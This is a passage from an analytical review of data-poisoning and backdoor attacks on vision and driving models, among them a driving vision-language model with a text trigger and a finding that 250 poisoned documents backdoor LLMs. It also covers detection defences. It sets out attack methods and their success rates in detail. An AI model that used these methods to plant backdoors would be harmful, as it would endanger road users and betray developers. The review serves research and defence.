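The paper's summary gives a larger drop of 25%, which seems to come from a further step. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the US network that responded only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by 20 before passing the network on. Accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honestly trained network on the same signs, and accuracy on signs without it fell to 68.3%. Multiplying by 100 lowered these figures to 30.8% and 59.4%,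 and a drop of that size on ordinary signs would be hard to miss. An attacker who can only change training data cannot make this adjustment, because it requires editing the trained network.

### Changing nothing but labels

BadNets requires altered images as well as altered labels, but *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only the labels. Many datasets get their labels from paid crowd workers, who could therefore plant a backdoor even though they never have a chance to change the images.

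A network can learn to react to a trigger that never appears in its training images, because an image affects training only through the weight changes it causes. If the attacker can find wrong labels for ordinary images that push the weights in the same direction as triggered images would have, the network ends up with roughly the same backdoor. Jha and colleagues' method, called FLIP, looks for such labels in three steps.

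1. The attacker trains *expert models* on data with a conventional backdoor, for example by adding copies of all 5,000 truck images with the trigger and the label "deer". During training the attacker saves the weights at many points. These models only help to design the labels, and the victim never receives them.
2. The attacker then does *trajectory matching*. Starting from saved weights θₖ, one training step on the poisoned batch leads to θₖ₊₁. Another step from the same starting point uses the same batch, but with clean images and adjustable labels, and leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts the labels to make this quantity small:

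   ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

The attacker's loss is zero if the clean images with their new labels move the weights exactly as the triggered images did. At this stage a label can be a mixture, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. Crowd workers have to submit a single answer, so the attacker then selects which labels to flip. Each image's score is the highest value for any wrong class minus the value for the right class, and the attacker flips the labels with the highest scores.

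Jha and colleagues tested FLIP mainly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The trigger in the main test was a faint wave pattern over the whole image. With 1,000 labels flipped (2%), the victim network classified 99.4% of test trucks bearing the trigger as deer. Clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points according to the paper's summary, or by 1.7 points (from 92.38% to 90.68%) in its detailed results. With 500 flips the attack success rate was 87.2%, and with 150 it was 12.4%. Choosing trucks at random and labelling them "deer" took about ten times as many flips, so the attack depends mostly on choosing the right images.

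The results also depend on the trigger, the network and the image collection. A trigger that changed only three pixels had a success rate of 29.9% with 1,500 flips. With the wave pattern and the same number of flips, the success rate was 69.5% on an older network design called VGG-19 and 57.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with more classes.

FLIP can work even when the attacker does not know exactly which network the victim uses. Labels designed for one network, ResNet-32, had a 98% success rate on a similar network, ResNet-18. Labels made with a small ResNet had a 40% success rate on a vision transformer, a newer and quite different design. In that test, the victim had already trained the transformer on other images and retrained only its last layer.

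Labels can also come from another model. In *knowledge distillation*, a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher", and people had considered this a defence against backdoors. When Jha and colleagues gave a student clean images and the outputs of an ordinary backdoored teacher, only 0.2% of triggered images produced the attacker's answer. But a version of FLIP that can use mixed labels carried the backdoor over to the student. This could matter to companies that label road images with software, although the experiment used CIFAR-10.

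#### Repeating the experiment

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 1,500 flipped labels. With the wave trigger, their attack success rate averaged 99.73% over three training runs, compared with the published 99.8%. Clean accuracy was 89.47%, compared with the published 89.87%. Two research groups rarely agree this closely on a poisoning attack.

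A second trigger, a small black-and-white patch, gave 32.4%, compared with a published 99.9%. Dey and Islam point out that they put the patch in one corner of the image, while the published result used all four. They also ran the test only once. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the original figure was right, but the gap may reflect how much the attack depends on details of the trigger.

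Attacks on three other pairs of classes had success rates between 94.4% and 99.4%. For comparison, a network trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats, because dogs and cats look alike, but only 0.1% of the trucks with the trigger as deer. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels belonged to trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer", so someone who looked only for trucks labelled "deer" would have missed many of the changed labels.

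#### Letting the data supply the trigger

With FLIP, the attacker starts with a trigger and looks for labels that fit it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, instead looked for a trigger that the training images already contain. They trained an image generator to make two versions of each picture that differ in some feature unrelated to the class, such as the colour of the background. They then trained a second network to tell the versions apart. The attacker uses this second network to find the real training images that show the feature most strongly and changes their labels. Later, the attacker uses the generator to add the feature to any image they want misread.

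This attack needs far fewer wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 98.5% of the time after changing 0.1% of the labels outside the target class, or about 45 images. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images but 100 classes, changing 0.1% of these labels gave a success rate of 45.9%, and changing 0.5% gave 92.1%. On a set of German traffic sign images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most one percentage point. An attacker who could see only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data still succeeded 90.3% of the time.

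Xu and colleagues are much less impressed by FLIP than its inventors, Jha and colleagues. They report that it depends heavily on knowing the victim's network and that it failed on the German signs. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because Jha and colleagues got their best transfer between two closely related networks, and their own test on a transformer was much weaker. They also mostly added the trigger to images from a single class, while Xu and colleagues counted triggered images from every class except the target, which is harder.

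The same study offers the most direct test of whether training methods that tolerate wrong labels also protect against labels chosen by an attacker. Xu and colleagues trained the attacked models with five such methods, and none stopped the attack effectively. They suggest that this is because the methods are designed for random errors, while the attacker's wrong labels follow a consistent pattern that the model learns. Results are more mixed on whether software can find the wrong labels before training.

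The attack has a practical weakness on the road because the generator has to process the whole image before the classifier receives it. In the experiments, the generator also received the image's true class. An attacker can put a sticker on a sign by hand, but would need access to the camera's data to change the background colour of its images.

### Poison with correct labels

A person checking a dataset by eye might notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit", but wouldn't detect clean-label poisoning this way because the labels are correct. The attacker adds a faint pattern only to images that already belong to the target class, such as speed limit signs labelled "speed limit". If the network learns to associate the pattern with that label, the attacker can later add the pattern to a stop sign to get it classified as a speed limit sign.

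*A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) explains why it is harder to plant a backdoor with correctly labelled images than with the mislabelled ones used in BadNets. If a stop sign with a trigger is labelled "speed limit", only the trigger can account for the label, so the network has to learn it. But the number on a correctly labelled speed limit sign already accounts for the label, so the network has little need to learn a faint pattern as well.

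Barni and colleagues tested an attack that leaves labels unchanged on 16 types of German traffic sign, with about 1,000 training images of each. They added a wave pattern to 20% of the images of one type. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed above 95% for every type. With the weakest pattern in the test, the classifier assigned between 26% and 73% of signs carrying the pattern to the attacker's class, depending on which class that was. With the strongest, the range was 78% to 93%. These are averages over only the seven types of sign that were easiest to attack, so the figures for all 16 types would be lower. Barni and colleagues estimate that their method needs about ten times as many altered images as attacks with false labels.

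Newer attacks have brought this number down a long way, at least on small images. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, asked which faint pattern would stand out most against the natural variation in photographs. If δ is the pattern and Σ describes how pixel values vary together in natural images, the pattern stands out in proportion to

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

An attacker may not know Σ, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Yang and colleagues built this into the formula. For a pattern with a value gᵢ between −1 and 1 at each pixel, the attacker then has to maximise

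λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

where the Σ signs now stand for sums, λ and β are positive constants, and the first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels. The expression is largest when every pixel is at its limit and all neighbours have opposite signs. That is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide. No training or data is needed to find it.

They tested the pattern on four collections, with these results:

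| Collection | Image size in pixels | Training images | Altered images | Share of target class altered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 20 | 0.4% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 50 | 10% | 96.4% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 64 × 64 | 162,770 | 20 | 0.04% | 100% |
| IN-100 (part of ImageNet) | 224 × 224 | 129,395 | 520 | 40% | 83.8% |

The success rate here is the share of test images from other classes that the network put in the target class when the trigger was added. On CIFAR-10, altering a single training image gave a success rate of 74.4%. Most older clean-label attacks stayed below 1% on CIFAR-10 with only 20 altered images, including the wave pattern of Barni and colleagues, at 0.4%.

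This result does not show how to attack a car. The pattern works pixel by pixel, and a camera in a moving car will almost never line up its pixels with the squares of a printed checkerboard. Resizing the image would probably blur the pattern too. Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by adding the trigger to image files.

The choice of images to alter matters as well as the pattern. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) describes earlier work that picked images by the size of their loss, the strength of their gradient, or how often the network learned them and then got them wrong again. All three criteria favour images that are hard for the network to classify. This plausibly helps because the network is more likely to rely on an added pattern when it can't easily classify an image from its contents.

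Some clean-label attacks need no trigger. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Guo and Liu describe one that makes the victim's network misclassify a particular image without altering that image. The attacker first trains a separate network to classify the target image, such as a black card, as a dog. The attacker then adjusts a real dog picture until its internal features in that network are close to the card's, while keeping it recognizable to a person as a dog. If the victim trains a network on this picture with its correct label, "dog", the network may learn to associate the card's features with dogs. To use this attack against a car, the attacker would have to choose a specific view in advance, which is hard with a sign that the camera sees from many distances.

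### How many images, and how the victim trains

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) warned early on that the success rates of poisoning attacks were highly sensitive to the test conditions and might not carry over to realistic ones. Studies often report these rates as if they depended only on the attack. More recent work has made it clearer which conditions matter.

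Poisoning more images raises an attack's success rate, sometimes sharply. In Yang and colleagues' IN-100 test, increasing the number of altered images from 460 to 520 raised the success rate from 59.2% to 83.8%. A clean-label attacker is limited to images from the target class, which had only 1,300 in this test, so 520 was already 40% of them. An attacker who can change labels avoids this limit by using images from every class.

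Diluting poisoned samples in a larger dataset apparently does not protect language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

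The image experiments change several things at once, so they don't settle the question. IN-100 has 2.6 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, yet the attack on it used 26 times as many altered images and a stronger pattern, and still had a lower success rate. The face collection is larger than either and needed only 20 altered images. So the total number of images can't be the main reason. Yang and colleagues point to the higher resolution and richer textures of IN-100, and to the smooth backgrounds of the face pictures, which make a checkerboard easier to learn.

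The type of network matters too. With 20 altered CIFAR-10 images, the checkerboard's success rate was 98.8% on one conventional network and 35.8% on a small vision transformer. With 100 images, the rate on the transformer rose to 53.6%. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports something similar for other attacks, which reached only about 40% to 70% on some of its models with 1% of the training data poisoned and generally failed with less. But attacks can also work well on transformers. Yang and colleagues also took networks already trained on the full ImageNet collection and trained them further on the poisoned IN-100 data. The success rate was 79.2% on the transformer, compared with 82.1% and 84.5% on the two conventional networks. The checkerboard may have worked less well on the small transformer mainly because that network had learned everything less well, including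 the ordinary task, on which it scored only 83.8%.

An attack's success rate can vary by chance, even on the same network. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned data and different random starting points. The success rate of WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, so a study that trained only one network could have reported either figure.

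Training settings can also weaken a backdoor unintentionally. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studied *federated learning*, in which many participants train on their own data and combine the results. When the honest participants raised their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.05 to 0.5, the highest success rate of a simple mislabelling backdoor fell by 13 percentage points, and the backdoor faded up to 80% sooner. An attacker who supplies labels to a company usually can't control these settings and probably doesn't know them.

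### From image collections to cars

Most of these experiments use very small images. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and studies of German traffic signs often shrink their images to the same size, as *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) did with 39,209 training images. Researchers like small images because training on them takes less computing power. But the one large-image test of the checkerboard needed far more poison, and nobody can predict from a 32-pixel sign how an attack would work on a full camera frame. Xu and colleagues also used ImageNet, which has larger images, so not every attack requires small ones.

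The success rates also apply only if the attacker has already managed to tamper with the training. Gu and colleagues gave the attacker control of the entire training process. FLIP's attacker needs to change hundreds of labels, and the attack works best with a copy of the images to train the expert models on. A 99% success rate is therefore the chance that the backdoor works once the poisoned data is in the training set and has passed whatever checks the developer makes. The chance of getting that far may be much lower, and it depends on how companies collect and check their data, which no experiment on CIFAR-10 can measure.

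## Experiments with poisoned training data for driving tasks

Poisoning a detector's training data gives an attacker more options than poisoning a classifier's, because every annotated object in an image has its own box and class. The attacker can change an object's class label, delete its annotation so that the detector learns to ignore it, or draw a box where nothing exists.

All three work through the same step of training, which compares the detector's proposed boxes with the annotations. A proposed box that overlaps an annotated object should receive that object's class, and any other box should count as background. The attacker plants a backdoor by falsifying annotations only where a trigger is present.

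### Detectors that report the wrong object or none

A detector can report two objects in the same place, so a false class is less useful to an attacker than it seems. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that earlier studies counted an attack as successful whenever the detector reported the attacker's class, even if it also reported the true class. They retested BadDet, a 2022 attack that relabels objects carrying a trigger, on three detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The detectors reported the attacker's class for more than 99% of triggered objects, but still reported the true class for 45% to 76% of them. A car that receives both "stop sign" and "speed limit" for one sign might well stop.

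BadDet+ suppresses the true class by changing the training loss as well as the data. Let z be the detector's raw score for the true class and τ a threshold. For every proposed box that largely overlaps an object with a trigger, the attacker adds the penalty

−log[1 − σ(z − τ)], where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The penalty is 0.007 if the score lies 5 below the threshold, but about 5 if it lies 5 above. Training therefore lowers the true class's score. The model then predicts the false class if the attacker relabelled the object, or treats the object as background and misses it if the attacker deleted its annotation.

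The researchers trained four detectors on street photographs of traffic signs, editing small blue squares onto the signs. They then tested the detectors on photographs of real signs with physical triggers. The experiment did not use a vehicle. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over three trigger positions. Figures in brackets show how often the detector also reported the true class.

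| Detector | Sign vanishes: data poisoned | Sign vanishes: data and loss changed | Wrong class: data poisoned | Wrong class: data and loss changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 14.5 | 59.6 | 79.8 (81.2) | 85.2 (44.4) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5 | 62.0 | 94.1 (99.0) | 89.8 (26.8) |
| DINO | 70.3 | 85.2 | 79.8 (22.2) | 81.5 (18.5) |
| YOLOv5 | 35.5 | 65.6 | 82.1 (21.8) | 67.7 (30.9) |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoning the data alone is an unreliable way to plant a strong backdoor in a detector. The results for FCOS and Faster R-CNN support this, since both kept reporting the true class alongside the false one even when the researchers poisoned every image they could. The other two detectors are exceptions, at least when the backdoor is meant to make them report a wrong class. On YOLOv5, relabelling alone worked better than BadDet+ by both measures, and on DINO it worked almost as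 well.

BadDet+ also requires control of the training code, which a company hired to train the model would have but an annotator would not. The experiments poisoned half of the training images. The backdoor lowered the sign detectors' standard accuracy score on ordinary images by 1 to 6 points, depending on the detector and the attack.

#### A person under an umbrella

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) assumed a much weaker attacker, who works for an annotation company and can change labels but not images or training code. This attacker must use a trigger already in the images. The researchers chose a spatial relation between two objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead.

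This relation is easy to define using the boxes in the annotations. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's left and right edges must lie within the umbrella's width. A program that searched COCO for pairs meeting these conditions found 3,645 of them in 1,779 of the 118,287 training images (1.5%). The attacker then relabelled each person in these pairs as a stop sign, or deleted the person's annotation.

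The detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 learned the rule after 10 and 15 passes through the poisoned data, respectively. The researchers used a phone in a fixed position to film real people with real umbrellas. In six videos with different lighting, angles and distances, the detectors made the intended error in 95.7% to 100% of frames. In three more videos the umbrella moved about, and the average rate of intended errors was between 95.4% and 98.0%. The attack was also sometimes triggered in frames where the umbrella was not in the right position, at an average rate of 0.5% to 3.9%, and 11% in the worst video.

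The success rate levelled off only once more than 0.9% of the training images were poisoned. This attacker can't add images, so if a relation is too rare in the dataset, the attacker has to find another one. But a common relation is easier to detect. People carry umbrellas whenever it rains, so a developer who checked correctly labelled pictures of people under umbrellas would find the problem. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss it, because accuracy fell by less than one point.

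No vehicle moved in these tests either, and the greatest distance was 17 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that in about 1.2 seconds, so the videos don't show whether the person would go undetected early enough in the approach to matter.

#### Is poisoned data enough?

The two studies seem to contradict each other, because Zhao and colleagues succeeded by altering only the labels, a method Dunnett and colleagues call unreliable. The choice of detector may explain part of the difference. Both models that learned the umbrella rule belong to the YOLO family, and plain relabelling also beat BadDet+ on YOLOv5. Nobody seems to have tested whether Faster R-CNN, the design that resisted deleted annotations most strongly, learns the umbrella rule.

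The triggers differ even more. The blue squares were between 4 and 24 pixels wide and had to work on any type of sign, while an umbrella is often as wide as the person under it and the attack targeted only people. Differences in counting rules explain less. Zhao and colleagues did not report how often the detector found both a person and a stop sign, so their figures for wrong classes could include some of these double reports. Their figures for vanishing people can't, because a frame counted only if the detector missed the person.

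The results suggest that poisoned data can be enough to fool some detectors when the trigger is large and distinctive, but that an attacker can't count on this with an unknown detector. Across the studies, making an object vanish was usually harder than changing its class. When Zhao and colleagues attacked the person and the umbrella at once, changing both classes worked in almost every frame and removing both worked in 95.4% of frames.

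### Lanes and road surfaces

A lane detection model outputs lane boundaries as lists of points rather than classes, so a poisoner has to draw these lines in the wrong place. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, using a trigger of two traffic cones, one upright and one lying on its side, placed close together in the next lane near the boundary. They could not find this arrangement in common traffic datasets, so it was unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident.

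The attacker in this study supplies data or annotations and doesn't know what type of model the victim will train. The researchers edited cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images and bent the annotated lane boundaries in those images towards another lane. They trained four models of different designs and measured the angle between the true and predicted directions of travel. On test images with cones, models trained on unpoisoned data were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees. With 20 poisoned images, about 0.6% of the training set, the error rose to between 15.8 and 24.6 degrees. Adding more poisoned images made little further difference, and errors on ordinary images hardly changed.

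Han and colleagues also designed a version whose annotations look correct, because an inspector could notice boundaries that don't follow the road. It exploits the way training software shrinks large photographs before the network receives them. Each pixel of the small image depends on a few pixels of the large one, and an attacker who alters mainly those can make the two images look quite different. The inspector sees a road that bends right, with correct boundaries and no cones. After shrinking, the image shows a road that bends left, with cones, but the annotation still describes a right bend. Models trained on such images were off by 21 to 35 degrees when the cones appeared. The attacker has to know the shrinking method, but most of the 21 open-source lane models the team examined used one of two common methods.

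This study went further than the others in this section because it used real vehicles. Han and colleagues put cones on the ground as a physical trigger, in a car park and on a normal road. They ran the poisoned models on a small unmanned ground vehicle and on a development car from Baidu's Apollo driving project. The ground vehicle mistook a right bend for a left bend, turned left and hit the trees beside the road, so the attack succeeded at the system level. However, they mainly document these drives with pictures and videos, and give no success rate over repeated runs. The models are also from 2022 or earlier.

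#### Relabelling every pixel

*Semantic segmentation* assigns a class to every pixel, which lets a car distinguish road from pavement. Earlier attacks on it mostly relabelled objects as background. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used BDD100K, a set of driving images, to test four kinds of relabelling: cars as people, cars as road, road as cars, and pavement as road.

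The attacker poisons some images and their pixel labels but does not know the victim's model. To plan the attack, the researchers trained a substitute model and used it to choose the trigger's shape, size, position and transparency. They also used it to measure the distance between the average features of each pair of classes, since similar classes should be easier to swap. Cars and road were one of the closest pairs.

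The attack success rate was between 90% and 98% across three models and all four changes when the triggers were faint circles or triangles. The rate depended strongly on which object the attacker wanted to hide. With road as the false class, it was 94% for cars, 75% for people, 41% for riders and 1% for trains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure with trains to the small number of trains in the data. Moving the trigger from the centre of a car to a random place outside it lowered the success rate from 94% to 70%.

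The paper describes the loss of accuracy on clean images as small, which is true of two of the models. The third, PSPNet, scored 58.9 on clean images when trained on unpoisoned data, and between 49.1 and 50.5 after three of the four attacks. A developer who knew what score to expect would probably investigate a drop that large.

The backdoor can also be limited to certain objects. In one test, the trigger worked only on red cars, making the model label them as road with success rates of 90% to 92%. All of these triggers were digital, and none of the tests involved a moving vehicle. The researchers suggest that an attacker could print the trigger as a sticker, but the reported tests don't show whether a faint, partly transparent circle would still work when printed and filmed by a moving camera.

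### Poisoning without false labels

#### Faint patterns in traffic signs

Some attacks leave every annotation correct and aim to prevent the model from learning anything useful. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested one on a traffic sign classifier. Adversarial images are usually made by changing pixels to increase the loss, but this attack changes the training images to reduce it, adding the same faint pattern to every image of a class. The network can then predict each label from its pattern and achieve a low loss without learning what the sign looks like. It fails on real signs because they don't have the pattern.

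On German traffic signs, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.9% to 10.6% when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 of its 255 levels. With a limit of 4 levels, which makes the pattern barely visible, accuracy fell to 52.1%. But these results required poisoning the entire training set. When 5% of the training images were clean, accuracy stayed above 90%, probably because the network could reduce its loss on those images only by learning the signs themselves.

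The attack is therefore poorly suited to targeting a company that combines data from several sources. It is also easy to notice, since any test on clean signs would show an accuracy of 10.6%. Hapuarachchi and colleagues undid the two weaker versions on the German signs by converting the training images to greyscale. The experiment was digital and involved no vehicle, and the attacker knew the network's design.

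#### Placing the poison beside the road

*Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who poisons training data without tampering with the dataset. The attacker rents electronic billboards next to traffic lights in a city where a company's cars are collecting training data. The billboards show a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. The images are genuine and a human labels every light honestly, but a network trained on them may learn to use the animals as well as the lights. Once the company has put the trained cars into service, the attacker switches the animals, showing a cat at green, a fish at red and a dog at yellow.

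The researchers tested this in CARLA, an open driving simulator. A traffic light classifier scored 99.6% in the town where it had been trained and 65.5% in a second town, which gave its developers a reason to retrain it there. Retraining without the attack raised its accuracy in the second town to 98.3%, even with billboards in view. After retraining with misleading billboards, accuracy under attack fell as follows:

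| Lights with a misleading billboard during retraining, out of 37 | Accuracy after the switch |
|---|---|
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 9 | 64% |
| 18 | 62% |
| 37 | 34% |

With three classes, 34% is about the accuracy expected from guessing. The false lesson also carried over to lights that had no billboard during retraining. When the attacker used different locations after the switch, accuracy was 85% with 3 billboards and 63% with 18.

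The images came from a car driving around simulated towns, but the study measured the classifier's answers, not whether a car ran a red light. The attacker needs no computer access but does need, among other things, billboards synchronised with the lights and knowledge of where and when a company gathers data. The classifier's design probably helped the attack, since the classifier seems to have received camera images that included the billboards. A system that first locates the light and then classifies only that small region would have much less opportunity to learn from the dogs on the billboards. Patel and colleagues also assumed that all the retraining data came from the attacker's city, but a company could mix in images from other cities.

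### Models that plan as well as see

A poisoned detector affects the car's path only if the planning software acts on its error. When one trained system both interprets the scene and chooses what to do, poisoned training data can affect the car's actions more directly.

#### Accelerating at the wrong moment

*Behavioural cloning* trains a model to copy an expert driver, using images paired with the action the expert took in each. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) used a simple car-racing game with five actions. They put a red square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of some images in which the expert accelerated, without changing the recorded actions. After training with the square in 5% of the acceleration images (2.3% of the whole dataset), the model accelerated almost every time it was shown the square. Without the square, its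 average score was 839, compared with 841 for a model trained on clean data.

The harm depended heavily on timing. An attacker who showed the square at 100 random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, because accelerating on a straight road does little damage. A second attacker also made 100 attempts, but only when the model was nearly certain of an action other than accelerating, as it would be in a sharp bend. The score then fell to −4,732. A misreading rate averaged over all frames would not show this difference.

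The car was moving, but only in a game. The square was digital, so the attacker had to alter the model's input while it was driving. The better-timed attack also required reading the probabilities the model gave to each action. Someone with that much access to a real car might have simpler ways to interfere with it.

#### Graffiti and a translated question

Vision-language models can also be attacked through the text they receive. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, trained a driving model that answers questions about images from six cameras. Their trigger combined graffiti on a building with a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's answer in every test on both the small and larger versions of the model. Averaged over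 poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, it succeeded 86.7% of the time on the small version and 90% on the larger one.

The graffiti contributed little to the attack's success. On its own, it had an average success rate of 30% on the small model and 11.7% on the larger one, while the translated question alone reached 85% and 95%. Wang and colleagues argue that the graffiti makes the trigger more specific, and it did slightly reduce false activations on the small model. The larger model had no false activations even without the graffiti, and adding it lowered the success rate. The individual success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each is based on only about 20 test cases.

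A person who sprays graffiti on a wall can't choose the language of the questions the car's software sends to the model, so the study is stronger evidence about poisoned text than about poisoned scenery. An image generator added the graffiti to the pictures, and the study used no moving vehicle. An attack counted as successful if the model produced a preset piece of text, and the study did not test whether a car would act on it. The study also covers only models with a planted backdoor, whereas other attacks use written signs to mislead vision-language models that nobody has poisoned.

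#### A predicted future without the rider

A *video world model* predicts how a scene will continue. From the last few camera frames it generates the next ones, along with an internal numerical representation of that future. A separate action module can use this representation to plan the car's *waypoints*, the positions that it should pass through. If X stands for the observed frames, H for the representation of the future, c for the route command and A for the waypoints, then

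H = F(X) and A = G(H, c)

where F is the world model and G the action module. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, poisoned F and left the training data for G alone.

The experiments used sequences of eight frames from the front camera. The model sees the first four frames and learns to predict the last four. In the poisoned sequences, the researchers edited an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames. They left the last four, which had never contained the rider, unchanged, so someone who inspected only those frames would find nothing wrong. But the model learned from the complete sequences that this rider disappears and leaves the road clear.

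The false prediction then affects the planned path through the action module. This module first learns from unaltered recordings of human driving to continue when H represents a clear road and to give way when H represents someone in the path. When the yellow rider later appears, the poisoned world model produces an H that represents a clear road, so the action module plans to drive on. In one example, waypoints based on a clean world model moved left to avoid the rider, while those based on the poisoned one went straight ahead.

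With 5% of the sequences poisoned, the rider was missing from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of tests. The action module selected "continue" when it should have slowed or stopped in 90.3%, and both errors occurred together in 86.2%. With 2.5% poisoned, both occurred in 70%. The clean system made both errors in 12.5% of the same tests. The backdoor was also imprecise, with a rider in blue triggering both errors 24.6% of the time and a yellow bicycle 31.4%. A developer who tested the system with many cyclists might therefore notice that something was wrong.

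Ordinary performance measures did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned system's planned paths on unaltered scenes were about as close to the recorded paths as the clean system's were, and its generated video scored slightly better. The attacker only needs to add a small share of altered clips to the video used to adapt the world model, which is plausible if a developer uses driving recordings from outside the company.

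Shuai and colleagues digitally inserted the rider into both the training and test images, and no vehicle moved, even in a simulator. They scored each planned path once and did not let the system drive on and receive new images. In traffic, the rider would grow larger in every new frame, and the car would plan again many times before reaching them. The backdoor would have to keep erasing the rider throughout the approach, but its joint success rate dropped from 86.2% to 64.8% in tests that included sequences with the rider in only some of the four observed frames. The test system used only a front camera. A lidar would still detect a real rider, but this would help only if the lidar data reached the planner without passing through the poisoned model.

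## Tests of methods for finding wrong labels and hidden triggers

The poisoning experiments so far measured what happens after bad data has entered the training set unnoticed. A company that buys labels can try to prevent this by comparing each one with its image before training. A company that buys a finished model may never see the training data, but it can still search the model for a backdoor.

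### Checking labels against images

The simplest check compares an image's label with the labels of similar images. Pixels are a poor measure of similarity, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Developers therefore run each image through a network and compare the numbers that one of its later layers produces, the image's *features*. A *neighbour audit* finds the k images with the most similar features and computes

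d = (number of neighbours with a different label) / k

If 14 of the 20 nearest neighbours of an image labelled "cat" have other labels, d is 0.7. A simple rule is to delete every image with d above 0.5.

A *prototype audit* averages the features of all images with the same label to get one prototype per class. An image's score is its similarity to the closest prototype minus its similarity to its own label's prototype. The score is zero if the image fits its own label best. Wrong labels distort these averages, so a trimmed version drops the 20% of images in each class that are furthest from the average and then recalculates the average.

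Another method uses a classifier's predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe these steps:

1. Split the data into parts, train a model on all parts but one, and let it predict the labels of the remaining part. Repeat this until every image has predictions from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each category, average the probability that the models gave it over all images with that label. This average is the category's threshold.
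3. For each image, find the categories whose probabilities reach their thresholds and take the most probable of them. If it differs from the image's label, count the label as a suspected error.
4. Delete the suspects and train a new model on the rest, with extra weight for classes that lost many images.

Suppose the threshold for "speed limit" is 0.8. An image labelled "stop" is suspect if the model gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.85, but not if it gives 0.6. If the model were generally less confident on speed limit signs and the threshold were 0.55, a probability of 0.6 would also make the image suspect. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles carried the broader label "projectile".

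Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends on an object's true class and not on the particular image. This is reasonable for annotators who confuse leopards with jaguars, but not for FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, because its attacker picks individual images. Even without an attacker, the labels their method flags as wrong can differ from the errors people notice, as *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found on CIFAR-10.

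### Looking for clusters in a model's features

A backdoor can leave traces in the features of the model that learned it. If an attacker adds a yellow square to images of stop signs and labels them "speed limit", the images with that label form two groups, a large one of real speed limit signs and a small one of altered stop signs. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) points out that standard statistics can separate the groups if their averages are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. The method finds the direction in which the features vary most and deletes the images that lie furthest along it. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues instead divide each class into two clusters and treat the smaller one as suspicious.

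The direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with the attack, however. Genuine speed limit signs may differ more in lighting than they do from the poisoned signs. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, deal with this by first estimating the average μ and the covariance Σ of the clean images, with statistical methods that tolerate some bad data. They then rescale each image's features h to

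Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

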